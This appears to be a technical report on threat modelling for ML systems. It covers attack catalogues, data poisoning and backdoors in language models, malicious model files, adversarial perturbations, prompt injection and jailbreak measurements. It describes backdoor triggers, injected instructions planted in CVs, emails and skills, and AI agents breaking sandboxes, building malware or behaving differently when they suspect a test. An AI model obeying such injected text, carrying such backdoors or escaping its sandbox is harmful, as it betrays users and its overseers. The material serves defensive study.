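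The Adversarial ML Threat Matrix of 2020 grew into MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), which groups attack techniques by tactic, meaning what the attacker is trying to achieve at each step, from reconnaissance to final impact. Of the 16 tactics, 14 correspond to entries in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional intrusions. The other two are gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it. This arrangement suits a security team that wants to follow an intrusion from start to finish, but it gives a designer no procedure for turning a diagram into a list of threats.

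MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced a label for the evidence behind each ATLAS technique. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" means testers have made it work on a realistic system, and "Realized" means attackers have used it in an actual incident. The label does not indicate severity. For example, MITRE labels the general technique of acquiring public AI artifacts, such as model files, "Realized", though downloading a public file harms nobody by itself.

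ATLAS also changes quickly. It had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in September 2025, and Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?* listed 101 and 77 in August 2026, an increase of 59% in total. MITRE now publishes updates monthly, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026). A team that copied the list into its review template last year is missing many of the current entries.

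The US standards institute NIST (2025) publishes a taxonomy of attacks and defences that separates predictive systems, such as the filter, from generative ones. It classifies attacks by learning method, by stage, and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Poisoning the filter by email, for instance, is an attack on a predictive system at the training stage, by someone who controls a few training examples and need not know how the model works. These categories help when two people mean different things by "poisoning". The taxonomy does not rank attacks by severity, and it leaves out most ordinary software security. Apostol Vassilev, one of its authors, says other standards cover secure software development.

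OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, ranks the ten main risks for applications built on language models. The 2026 edition, as listed in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, starts with prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools or permissions than its task needs. The rest are supply chain risks, poisoning, unbounded consumption of resources, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in the stores that retrievers search, and improper handling of the model's output. One incident can fit several entries because the list mixes different kinds of problem. Prompt injection is an attack, disclosure is a consequence, improper output handling is a programming error, and misinformation may involve no attacker.

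According to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, a community vote accounted for 75% of the 2026 ranking and data on 7,714 incidents for the other 25%. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. CyberSaint takes this as a sign that losses are now concentrated in autonomous systems, but a ranking based mostly on votes is weak evidence for that. The incident data are also biased, because undetected poisoning goes unreported.

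The list does not cover conventional classifiers such as the spam filter. OWASP drafted a separate list for machine learning, but the reference page *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* describes it as dormant at version 0.3.

### Both methods on the spam filter

Suppose an analyst who knows web security but not ML applies STRIDE to the filter. At the training set, the analyst will probably take "tampering" to mean an intruder editing the database, and miss the billing company's competitor, whose junk mail about invoices arrives through the proper channel with correct labels. At the query interface, the analyst is more likely to take "information disclosure" to mean a missing login check than a paying customer who requests thousands of scores to train a copy of the filter, or who uses the scores to find out whether a particular letter was in the training set. The spammer who tries new wordings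 until one gets through may not look like an attacker, since missed spam is an everyday fault.

All of these are among the seven attacks in *Failure Modes* that break no access rule. The analyst would be much more likely to find the other four, which resemble supplier fraud, malicious downloads and ordinary exploits. Siva Kumar and colleagues similarly found, when they tried out their taxonomy at Microsoft and with 23 outside partners, that software developers and lawyers often translated ML failures into familiar attacks such as data theft.

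An analyst who works only from a catalogue of ML attacks would miss conventional software flaws. The page where staff correct labels might be open to SQL injection, or might let one customer read another's reported mail. An administrator might be able to lower the spam threshold without leaving a log entry. *Failure Modes* covers all software bugs in a single row, so an analyst using it would have no specific prompt to check that page. ATLAS includes general techniques for breaking into systems, but it describes what attackers do rather than the coding errors that let them in. *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) dealt with this by combining ATLAS with a search for conventional vulnerabilities in the code of ML projects.

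STRIDE also has an advantage with attacks that nobody has catalogued yet. A team designing an email assistant in 2020 would have found nothing about prompt injection in *Failure Modes*. But STRIDE's "elevation of privilege" category might have led the team to ask whether a stranger could make the assistant do something only the user may do.

It is sensible to apply STRIDE to every element, then use an attack catalogue wherever a model receives data from outsiders or returns answers to them. Zhang and colleagues similarly combined two kinds of expertise, with an architect mapping the data flows while a data scientist pointed out weaknesses specific to ML.

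### What researchers have measured

No published experiment seems to have compared STRIDE with a catalogue on how many threats analysts find in an ML system, or on how closely analysts using either method agree with each other, so the expected misses described above are inferred from how the methods work. In 2022, *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* found no concrete application of the full threat assessment process to ML. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) still called the field "nascent and underexplored".

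*Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) reviews experiments on STRIDE that measured how many threats teams found and how many were correct. In one experiment, teams that applied STRIDE to each interaction between elements did better than teams that applied it to each element alone. This result favours examining the flow from mailbox to prompt over examining the mailbox by itself, although nobody has shown that it applies to ML.

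Grofsky (2025) compared more than 8,000 threats written by an AI tool with 243 written by experts for 15 case studies. The tool's threats were similar in meaning to the experts', and 85.4% could be matched to techniques in ATT&CK. But this similarity doesn't show whether the tool missed a serious threat, and ATT&CK contains few attacks on machine learning models.

An analyst's training may matter, though the evidence is slight. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals and found that concern about attacks on ML was associated with a background in security (p = 0.017 for education and 0.035 for work experience). They found no significant link with a background in ML. With so few people and six such tests, either security result could be due to chance. The survey also measured only concern,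 which may not make an analyst better at identifying attacks.

### Attack classes by stage, access and STRIDE type

The table below groups attacks by what the victim loses, which avoids the double entries in the pedestrian detector's matrix. An outsider controlling the model's output counts as tampering, even if the model is unchanged. Repudiation has no row because it concerns missing records, which can hinder the investigation of any attack.

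| Attack class | Pipeline stage | Access the attacker needs | STRIDE type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning through contributed data | Collection, retraining | An ordinary user's right to contribute | Tampering |
| Poisoning of stored data or training code | Collection, training | A break-in or an insider | Tampering |
| Backdoor planted by a supplier | Training | Control of some or all of the training | Tampering |
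| Altered model download | Before training or deployment | Write access to the site that hosts the model | Tampering |
| Adversarial perturbation | Inference | Control over an input, including a physical object | Tampering |
| Reprogramming | Inference | Permission to send queries | Tampering; denial of service if it uses up capacity |
| Prompt injection through a document or email | Inference | A way to place text where the application will read it | Elevation of privilege, often followed by information disclosure |
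| Jailbreak by the model's own user | Inference | An ordinary account | Disputed: elevation of privilege in the 2026 STRIDE-AI, but the user may gain no rights over anyone else |
| Membership inference | Inference | Permission to send queries | Information disclosure |
| Model inversion | Inference | Permission to send queries; sometimes the model file | Information disclosure |
| Model extraction | Inference | Permission to send many queries | Information disclosure |
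| Recovery of a customer's training data by a supplier | Training, then inference | Control of the training code, then access to the model | Information disclosure |
| Resource exhaustion | Inference | Permission to send queries | Denial of service |
| Exploitation of an ordinary software flaw | Any | Depends on the flaw | Any |

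## Attacks on training data, models and suppliers

Many of the attacks in the table above happen before anyone uses the model, and the label "tampering" is too broad to help plan a defence against them. For each attack, the threat model should record who can write to the data, the training code or the model file, and how much they would have to change. It should also record whether the effect would persist through the rest of training and whom it would harm.

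### How poisoning and backdoors work

In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to get particular inputs wrong. Marshall and colleagues describe an attacker who submits a genuine antivirus program to a malware detector, labelled as malware. If the detector's makers accept the label, the retrained detector blocks the antivirus program on machines that run both, which leaves those machines open to real malware. The attacker only needs to be able to submit samples. The detector's overall accuracy barely changes, because one program is a tiny part of what it examines.

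Indiscriminate poisoning degrades the whole model, as when an intruder alters the prices on the oil futures website. Suppose a program learns the average of 1,000 points centred on zero, and an attacker adds 50 false points at 10. The average moves to (50 × 10) / 1,050, or about 0.48, although the attacker supplied less than 5% of the data. If the false points were at 100, the average would move to about 4.8.

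One defence is to reject extreme values. If the program discards everything beyond 3, the attacker's 50 points can move the average by at most 0.14. Another is to learn the median instead of the average. If the genuine points follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the false points move the median by about 0.06, however far out they lie. "Robust" training methods similarly limit the influence of unusual examples, but they do little about examples that look genuine, such as the correctly labelled junk mail about invoices.

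To plant a backdoor, the attacker adds training examples in which a trigger, such as an odd phrase or a white square in the corner of an image, always comes with the attacker's chosen answer. The model learns this association alongside its proper task and behaves normally until an input contains the trigger. Average accuracy is a poor way to detect a backdoor. If the trigger occurs in one input in 10,000 and the model gets all of those inputs wrong, an accuracy of 98% falls only to 97.99%. On test data without the trigger, accuracy may not fall at all.

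### Who can write to the training data

Developers of language models collect much of their training text from the public web. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways to exploit this. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so a person who buys an expired domain on the list controls what later users of the dataset download from that domain. Wikipedia's official snapshots copy articles in a documented order, so an attacker can predict when a snapshot will reach a page and edit the page just beforehand.

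Attackers can also poison training data by posting text in the comment sections of web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often such text would reach a training set. Of 181,857 web pages, 3.4% had a comment section. Text extraction software kept 71.9% of the test comments, and typical filters for format, language and quality then kept 5.5% of the pages containing them. Multiplying these three rates gives about 0.13% of pages.

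At that rate, an attacker would need about 186,000 attempts on random pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the training set, or about 6,300 if they tried only pages with a comment section. The real numbers would be higher, because Graf and colleagues inserted their comments into saved copies of pages, where no moderator could delete them. Poisoning through automated adverts did not work, because their content does not appear in the extracted text.

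People already publish material to try to influence models. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts that tried to make AI models repeat propaganda. Researchers later found popular chatbots citing its sites. These citations don't prove that the chatbots' training data was poisoned, because a chatbot that searches the web can cite a site it never trained on.

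### How much poison an attacker needs

Earlier research usually measured poison as a percentage of the training data, which implied that attacking a larger model would take far more poisoned data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

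With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, while 100 were not enough for any size. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset). In that case, the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

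Anthropic cautions that the finding may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours, so ExecutiveGov overstates it by reporting that 250 documents work on a model "of any size". Anthropic also argues that the attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen text into the training set, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

The share of poisoned data matters for some attacks. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a model to love a particular subject, such as Catholicism, and had it write short answers to everyday questions. They then removed every answer that visibly referred to the subject. Other models trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 and 6,000, which suggests that the 40% share mattered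 more than the count. One possible reason this differs from Souly and colleagues' result is that the preference had no trigger. Clean examples may weaken a general preference, but they don't contradict a rule about a trigger phrase that never appears in them.

Adding clean data can even make an otherwise ineffective poisoning attack work. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to reply only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered Michael in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered anyone else in German. Training for the same number of steps on the 5,000 lists alone had no effect.

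Their explanation is that every poisoned example contains both the number task and the name, so the data do not show which of the two goes with German. Linking German to the task takes a smaller change to the model, but ordinary conversation doesn't involve the task, so the German never appears. The clean lists show that the task can occur without German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model:

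L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

L is the strength of the planted behaviour when the trigger is present, from 0 to 1. There are p poisoned and n clean examples, and q is their similarity, also from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent training's resistance to linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30), or 3%, without clean data. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples reduces the last term to 0.015 and raises L to 76%. If the clean data are unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 3%.

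The researchers chose the formula's constants for illustration, so the closeness of 76% to the measured 72% does not test the formula. The formula also does not explain why enough poison sometimes works on its own, as it did in another model they tried. The effect appeared in several settings. In a small handwritten-digit classifier, adding 9,000 clean images raised the backdoor's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5%. In a language model trained on examples of cheating on tasks, dilution raised the rate of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to triggered prompts from 6.7% to 15.7%.

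Apart from the digit classifier, these experiments used two small language models and poison that the researchers made themselves. They still show that a company may train a trial model on a supplier's data alone, see nothing wrong, and then get a backdoor when it mixes the same data with its own, so the trial should use the mixture.

### Whether the effect survives

After training on web text, a language model goes through several more stages of training before release, and its developers usually control the data for these later stages more closely. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor planted in the web text could survive these later stages. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on web text of which 0.1% was poisoned, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a user's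 computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run an attacker's program whenever a request mentioned a file path containing a certain company's name.

The researchers gave the agents 32 tries at each test request. At least one try produced the malicious command for 13.1% of requests with the smallest model, 51.9% with the middle one and 92.7% with the largest. These figures overstate the danger of a single request, since an 8% chance on each independent try would give a 93% chance of at least one success in 32 tries. They are more relevant to an attacker who needs only one success among many users. The poisoned models scored within a point of clean ones on standard benchmarks.

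The 0.1% amounted to some 500,000 documents, far more than 250. In a single training run with 2,500 documents, the largest model produced the command for 1.4% of requests. That run used a different trigger, a rare string of characters planted in the agent's input. The trigger also determines who is at risk. An attacker has to deliver the rare string to each victim, but the company's own staff would type the file path during normal work.

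Researchers disagree about whether larger models are safer. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) compared 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found the larger ones more susceptible, in line with Hu and colleagues. But when Graf and colleagues poisoned models to favour one brand over another, fine-tuning on clean data left about 40% of the effect in their smallest model and under 15% in one about ten times larger. Preferences may be easier to overwrite than triggered commands, but the two experiments differed in too many ways to be sure.

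Retraining a supplier's model on a company's own clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) describes a backdoor that researchers at Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo planted with as few as 90 examples. Its trigger was the length of the input, so a long conversation could set it off by accident. After substantial retraining on an unrelated task, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time.

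### Models and code from suppliers

A company that downloads a model can also be attacked when it opens the file. Python rebuilds objects saved in its built-in format, pickle, by following instructions in the file, and these can call almost any function on the computer. A malicious file can therefore steal passwords before the model has processed any input. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle files in 44.9% of popular repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. Safer formats such as SafeTensors store only the weights, but many owners keep the pickle file alongside the new one.

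The available protections are incomplete. Scanners look for functions known to be dangerous, but Kellas and colleagues built two malicious models that evaded leading ones. A restricted loader in the ML library PyTorch permits only a short list of functions, but about 15% of the pickle-only repositories they sampled held a model it could not open. Some libraries switch it off for that reason. The researchers' own loader works out what a model needs from the source code of the library that made it. In their test, it blocked all 84 malicious models but also a fifth of the 252 harmless ones.

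Flaws in ML libraries can expose even users who take precautions. Hugging Face's Diffusers library has a setting that blocks unreviewed code in downloaded models. The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026) explains that the library checked for such code during the first of two requests to Hugging Face's site, so code that appeared only at the second request could still run. Hugging Face fixed this in version 0.38.0.

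A similar flaw affected Hugging Face's Transformers library. People had downloaded vulnerable versions an estimated 232 million times, according to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Hugging Face Transformers library allowed arbitrary code execution*. SC Media says the flaw affects only recent versions used with one optional package, but OSV's vulnerability database entry, *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. A company that isn't sure whether it is affected should install the update.

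Datasets can pose the same risk. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems through the software that processes uploaded datasets, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* notes.

Openly malicious models seem to be rare. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face in November found five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads in total. Two days before the scan, Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories that an AI agent had used to distribute password-stealing code, according to *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (ThreatRoundup, 2026).

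Finding few hidden programs is little evidence that the weights are safe, because a backdoor in the weights looks like any other set of numbers. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* describes how the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear fine-tuned a public model to write code with a serious security hole. This took ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100. Her ten examples are not comparable with 250 documents hidden in web text because she controlled the whole fine-tuning process, but anyone who publishes a modified model has the same control.

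A company that pays someone else to train its model faces the same problem. Marshall and colleagues describe a provider that delivers a virus detector built to let one particular virus through. Once the customer discovers this, it can't trust the model or any data the provider supplied. They recommend training sensitive models in-house. This is realistic for a spam filter, but most companies can't train their own large language model.

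### Defences and their limits

Signing, access control and patching defend against many of these attacks. But these measures protect files and computers, so they help little when the attacker is a permitted contributor or a legitimate supplier.

| Attack | Ordinary control | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder edits stored data or training code | Access control; a log of changes | Poison in a permitted contribution |
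| Someone replaces a model on a download site | The maker's digital signature | A backdoor already present when the maker signed |
| A new owner of an expired domain changes its content | A checksum recorded with each address | Poison present when the dataset's publisher made the checksum |
| A model file runs code on opening | A weights-only format; an isolated machine | A backdoor in the weights |
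| An attacker exploits a library flaw | Patching | Flaws that nobody has reported or fixed |
| A training provider plants a backdoor | None of the three, since the provider has legitimate access | The backdoor |

Marshall and colleagues suggest monitoring for poisoned data that arrives through a permitted route and rejecting examples that make the model worse. To find these examples, the development team trains the model with and without a batch of data and compares the results on trusted test data. This method suits indiscriminate poisoning but may miss a backdoor, because a backdoor leaves results on ordinary inputs unchanged.

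Filtering by content has limits too. Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences against their hidden-preference attack, including a filter designed with exact knowledge of how the attack worked, and none reliably removed the effect. The test was severe, because every training example in the main experiments was poisoned. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes rewriting the training text, but the results are mixed. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims. Paraphrasing every answer did not stop Draganov and colleagues' attack. Questioning the finished model sometimes revealed that attack, though less often when it had a trigger.

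Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check what an agent does. Ordinary code can block a download from an unknown site, whether a backdoor or a prompt injection caused it. Checking actions does not help when the harm is in an answer that looks normal, such as a virus detector calling malware harmless or a few lines of insecure code. The company then needs separate checks on the answer, such as a second detector from another supplier or a security review of the code.

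## Attacks that change a deployed model's output

A spammer who rewords a message until it reaches the inbox changes only the filter's input, not its training data or weights. Such attacks affect one inference at a time. They leave no evidence in the model and often need only an ordinary user's access. The attacker usually works out a small numerical change to the input if the target is a classifier, and writes text if it is a language model.

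### Adversarial perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is a deliberate, usually small change to a valid input that makes a model give a wrong output. Finding one is an optimisation problem. Let x be the input, a list of numbers called features, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Let y be the right answer and f the model. The attacker looks for the change δ that solves

maximise Loss(f(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i

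The loss measures how wrong the model's output is. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, while the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to increase the loss. The limit ε keeps each change too small to notice.

A linear model shows why tiny changes can be enough. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so changing feature i by δᵢ moves the score by wᵢ × δᵢ. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker adds ε to every feature with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every feature with a negative one. The score rises by

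ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

If a model has 1,000 features of weight 0.1 and an attacker shifts each feature by ε = 0.01, each shift changes the score by 0.001, but together they change it by 1. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and typically changes the score by 0.01 × 0.1 × √1,000, or about 0.03. A model can therefore perform well under random noise and still fail under a deliberate change of the same size.

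Many neural networks behave almost linearly when the input changes only slightly. The attacker calculates how strongly each feature affects the loss, uses those figures in place of the weights, changes the input slightly and repeats the process. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) reports that programs of this kind that need little computation break defences for image models far more effectively than people can. Text is harder to attack this way because a word cannot change by 1% and the message still has to say what the spammer wants.

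The formula describes an untargeted attack, in which the attacker accepts any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular answer t and minimises Loss(f(x + δ), t) instead. For example, a driver who wants a speed camera to misread their number plate needs only an untargeted attack, but would need a targeted one to have the fine sent to a neighbour.

Some attackers only need to lower the model's confidence. Suppose a spam filter is a linear model that converts its score s into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) and sends everything above 0.9 to the junk folder. Lowering s by 1 reduces a probability of 0.95 to about 0.87, so the message goes to the inbox even though the filter still gives it a high probability of being spam.

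#### What the attacker can see and touch

An attacker with full access can calculate the best change directly from the weights. Otherwise, the attacker has to learn from the model's answers. Nasr and colleagues distinguish interfaces that return scores from those that return only the final answer. If the linear model above returns its exact score, the attacker can send the original input, then change one feature at a time, and learn all 1,000 weights from 1,001 queries. If the service rounds the score to two decimal places, changing a feature by 0.01 moves the score by only 0.001 and usually has no visible effect, so the attacker has to make larger changes. If the service returns only "spam" or "not spam", the attacker can look for a message close to the threshold and see which changes push it across, which usually takes many more queries. The attacker can also develop the attack on a similar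 model, since a change that fools one model often fools another. Hiding scores and limiting queries therefore make the attack harder but do not rule it out.

A digital attack alters the data that the model receives, while a physical attack alters an object in the camera's view, such as a road sign. A physical change has to work at different distances and angles and in different light, so the attacker maximises the average loss over many simulated views. The attacker also controls only a small part of the image, such as the area covered by a sticker. The pixels there can change as much as the printer allows, so a limit on area replaces the limit ε.

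Physical attacks are harder to make reliable but may need less access. Anyone can put a sticker on a road sign, but an attacker must break into a car's computer to alter the images inside it. As with the altered X-ray, the access needed may affect the severity rating.

Developers can make a model more resistant by training it on perturbed inputs. Nasr and colleagues report that this gives meaningful protection only if training keeps computing new perturbations against the model as it changes. Even then, the protection covers only the kind of change used in training. A model trained against ε = 0.01 may still fail at ε = 0.05, or when someone applies a sticker.

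### Prompt injection

A language model processes every part of its prompt with the same weights, so nothing in the model enforces a boundary between instructions and data. Applications place markers between the parts, and developers train models to prioritize the operator's instructions. But this priority is a tendency learned from examples, and a suitably worded passage elsewhere in the prompt can override it.

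A model that ignored every instruction in a document would be safer but less useful, since people ask assistants to follow the payment instructions on an invoice or the steps in a manual. The problem is most obvious with skills, which are folders of written instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a task such as making slides. Users often install skills written by strangers. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) point out in *SKILL-INJECT* that defences built to separate instructions from data hardly apply to a file that consists of instructions.

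One of the test skills used by Schmotz and colleagues contained an instruction to upload a copy of every edited document to a backup server. This is good practice if the company owns the server, but theft if an attacker does. When given no policy, agents carried out such ambiguous instructions 41% to 79% of the time, depending on the model. A policy forbidding the action generally lowered the rate, but not to zero. Schmotz and colleagues count it as a clear security failure only when an agent carries out the instruction despite such a policy. The same upload can therefore be a vulnerability in one company and normal operation in another, depending on what each has authorised.

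In direct prompt injection, the user types the hostile text, for example to make a shop's chatbot reveal the operator's hidden instructions. In indirect injection, someone without access to the system writes hostile text that the model later reads. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's screening model to approve it. The recruiter has done nothing unusual and may never see the sentence.

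If the model can only produce text, the attacker gets a false summary or an undeserved interview. An assistant with private data and tools can do more damage. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* uses the programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for an assistant that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. In the email assistant, a stranger's message supplies the instruction, the mailbox supplies the data and the send-mail tool sends the data out. Removing any one of these three stops the leak. The outgoing channel can be easy to miss. If the application loads a picture from a web address chosen by the model, the address can include a password, which the website's owner then receives.

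An attack that makes a model take an action doesn't need a way to send data to the attacker. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent mail. Text in a marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user misses the deadline, although no data leaves the mailbox.

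David C compares the assistant to a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using rights the attacker lacks. Developers can fix this flaw in ordinary software, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable".

### Jailbreaking

Jailbreaking means wording a request so that a model breaks the safety rules its maker gave it, for instance by presenting a request for dangerous instructions as research for a novel. Nasr and colleagues distinguish jailbreaking, in which a user works against the model's designer, from prompt injection, in which an attacker works against the user. This distinction leaves out attacks by a user on the operator of an application, which the table includes as direct injection.

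| Attack | Who writes the text | Whose intentions it defeats | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The user | The operator's | The application reveals hidden instructions or grants a forbidden discount |
| Indirect prompt injection | An outsider whose text the model reads | The user's, and usually the operator's | The assistant leaks mail or changes files |
| Jailbreaking | Usually the user | The model maker's | The model produces harmful text that the user wanted |

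The categories overlap, because a user can jailbreak a model to obtain an operator's password, and an outsider can put jailbreak wording in an email. An attack's wording is a poor guide to its severity. A user who jailbreaks a chatbot with no tools doesn't gain anyone else's data or permissions, although the answer may help the user harm people elsewhere. Microsoft calls harmful output a content-related issue if it has no security impact.

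### Why a success rate is not a severity

A success rate measures how often an attack works. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, and a 95% chance in 300. The attacker can also try once against many people. If 10,000 assistants read a hostile email that works on 1% of assistants, it would compromise about 100 of them.

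In practice, repeated attempts at an attack are seldom independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100. One likely reason for the difference is that some tasks are much easier to attack than others. If an attack works 10% of the time on a tenth of tasks and never on the rest, its average success rate is 1%, but at least one of 100 attempts would succeed on only about 10% of tasks.

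The formula can also underestimate an attacker, because people and programs learn from failed attempts. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) built a program that tried to extract three secrets from an application's hidden instructions. It sent ten prompts per round and rewrote them after each round. Against five defences that relied on a model to resist or detect the attack, the typical run leaked little for many rounds, then nearly everything in a single round. This happened in round 39 against the weakest defence and round 277 against the strongest. A test that stopped after 25 rounds would have missed all five leaks.

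None of these figures measures how much harm a successful attack does. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that sort search results, using documents containing hidden instructions to rank them first, and found that a high success rate did not always mean a severe loss of ranking quality. For example, moving one irrelevant document above another hardly affects the person searching.

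### Measurements on recent models

Dziemian and colleagues ran a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts at indirect prompt injection against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, worked with small changes in 21 of 41 scenarios and against nine models.

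The researchers call these rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because contestants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. But in most scenarios an attack counted only if the model's final answer also hid what had happened. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action about 16% of the time, nearly twice its official rate. A user who sees that an assistant has deleted a file has still lost it, so a severity rating should not depend on concealment alone.

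Newer models resist attacks of this type better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, gives results from a benchmark built from such contests. Attackers succeeded against the model 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others.

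These rates depend on the attacks as well as the model. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, July 2026) quoted a rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts. Anthropic's September figure for the same model was 4.8%, on a benchmark with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. The later test also let a safety filter send some requests to an older model, so the new attacks may not account for the whole increase.

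The benchmark replays fixed attacks. For coding tasks, the security company Gray Swan also trained automated attackers on 40 scenarios and gave them 200 attempts at each. Anthropic reports the results with and without "probes", which flag text in tool output that looks like an injected instruction.

| Attack on Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier attacker, no probes | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
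| Earlier attacker, probes on | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Stronger attacker, no probes | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Stronger attacker, probes on | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |

Against the stronger attacker, the probes blocked more than three-quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but blocked all of them in only two scenarios. They would help a user who receives one hostile file, but offer little protection against someone who can try 200 times. Anthropic considers the test highly permissive to the attacker, who trained on the test scenarios and, unlike real attackers, could retry without risking detection.

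In the test without probes, all the stronger attacker's successes came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1's safety filter sends requests that look like hacking to Opus 4.8, which answered about 64% of requests in that test. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This does not prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the others, because the filter may have sent the most dangerous ones to Opus 4.8. A data-flow diagram needs to show the fallback model, because a diagram with only Fable 5.1 would omit the component that failed.

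Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that its filter blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests in early testing, so fewer requests should go to the older model. Suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in the new model's output than in that of earlier models, which Anthropic says makes the new model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

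### What defences achieve against attackers who adapt

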